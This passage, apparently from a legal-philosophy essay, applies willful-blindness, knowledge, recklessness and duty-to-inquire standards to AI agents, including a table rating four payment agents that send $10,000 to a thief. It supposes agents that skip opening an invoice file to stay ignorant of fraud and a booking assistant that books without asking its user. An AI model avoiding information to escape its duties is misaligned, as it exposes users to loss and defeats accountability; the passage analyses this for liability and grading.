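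Sarch's restricted version gives a better result here because it depends on what the agent had a duty to do. A booking assistant can't reasonably inform itself by reading a private email, but it could have told Mei that the water was 40 °C and asked whether that was all right. That would have protected her without revealing anything. The agent's fault was booking without asking. If it had asked and she had confirmed the booking, it would not have been wrong to leave the email unread.

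An agent's duty to check could come from its instructions, which are easier to read than the duties of a profession. But a company should not escape responsibility by writing instructions that never require a check, so someone outside the company would have to decide what a payment agent or a booking assistant must find out before it acts.

### Recklessness, knowledge or a duty to check

Critics have proposed several replacements for the two-part test. The table applies them to four payment agents that each send $10,000 to a thief. The verdicts are inferences that assume the law treats the agents as it treats people.

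| Standard | Credence 0.9, skips the file to stay ignorant | Credence 0.9, never opens any file | Credence 0.3, skips the file to stay ignorant | No suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Global-Tech* test | At fault | Not at fault | Not at fault | Not at fault |
| Actual knowledge | Doubtful | Doubtful | Not at fault | Not at fault |
| Recklessness | At fault | At fault | Probably at fault | Not at fault |
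| Husak and Callender's duty to check | At fault if it wanted to avoid blame | Not at fault | At fault if it wanted to avoid blame | Not at fault |

Under Kennedy's approach, courts would drop willful blindness and decide directly whether the defendant knew, using avoidance as evidence. Simons notes that Gregory Gilchrist has also defended treating willful blindness as "mere evidence" of knowledge. This doesn't stretch the statute, but avoidance can be weak evidence of knowledge. In the earlier model of a payment agent that must stop if it finds fraud, the agent begins to avoid the file once its credence in fraud passes 0.25. A court that inferred knowledge from an unopened file would therefore sometimes attribute knowledge to an agent that thought fraud was much less likely than not.

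A recklessness standard would be simpler, because nobody would have to prove why the agent didn't look. Simons sees some merit in this, since the *Model Penal Code* limits recklessness to gross departures from how a law-abiding person would behave. Husak and Callender object that the standard would burden innocent people. An importer of legal goods from a country that produces drugs knows that someone might have hidden drugs in a shipment, and under a recklessness standard might have to search every crate.

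That objection is much weaker for a payment agent. If comparing two account numbers takes two seconds, checking 10,000 invoices takes less than six hours of computer time. At a credence of 0.3, skipping the check saves two seconds but has an expected loss of $3,000. The burden is greater when a check requires reading private messages or interrupting a person, but recklessness already allows for this because it covers only unjustifiable risks.

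Husak and Callender would instead create a separate, less serious offense of failing to make reasonable inquiries. It would punish willfully ignorant people for not looking, so a courier who refused to open a suspicious suitcase would be guilty even if it contained only clothes. Their definition of willful ignorance requires a wish to avoid blame, which few AI agents are likely to have, so a company would need to drop that condition before applying the rule to an agent.

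The rest of the idea works well for grading agents. An agent that doesn't open the file because it expects to find fraud has behaved just as badly if the invoice is genuine. Counting those cases would also give the company more evidence, since it could find the problem before any money was stolen.
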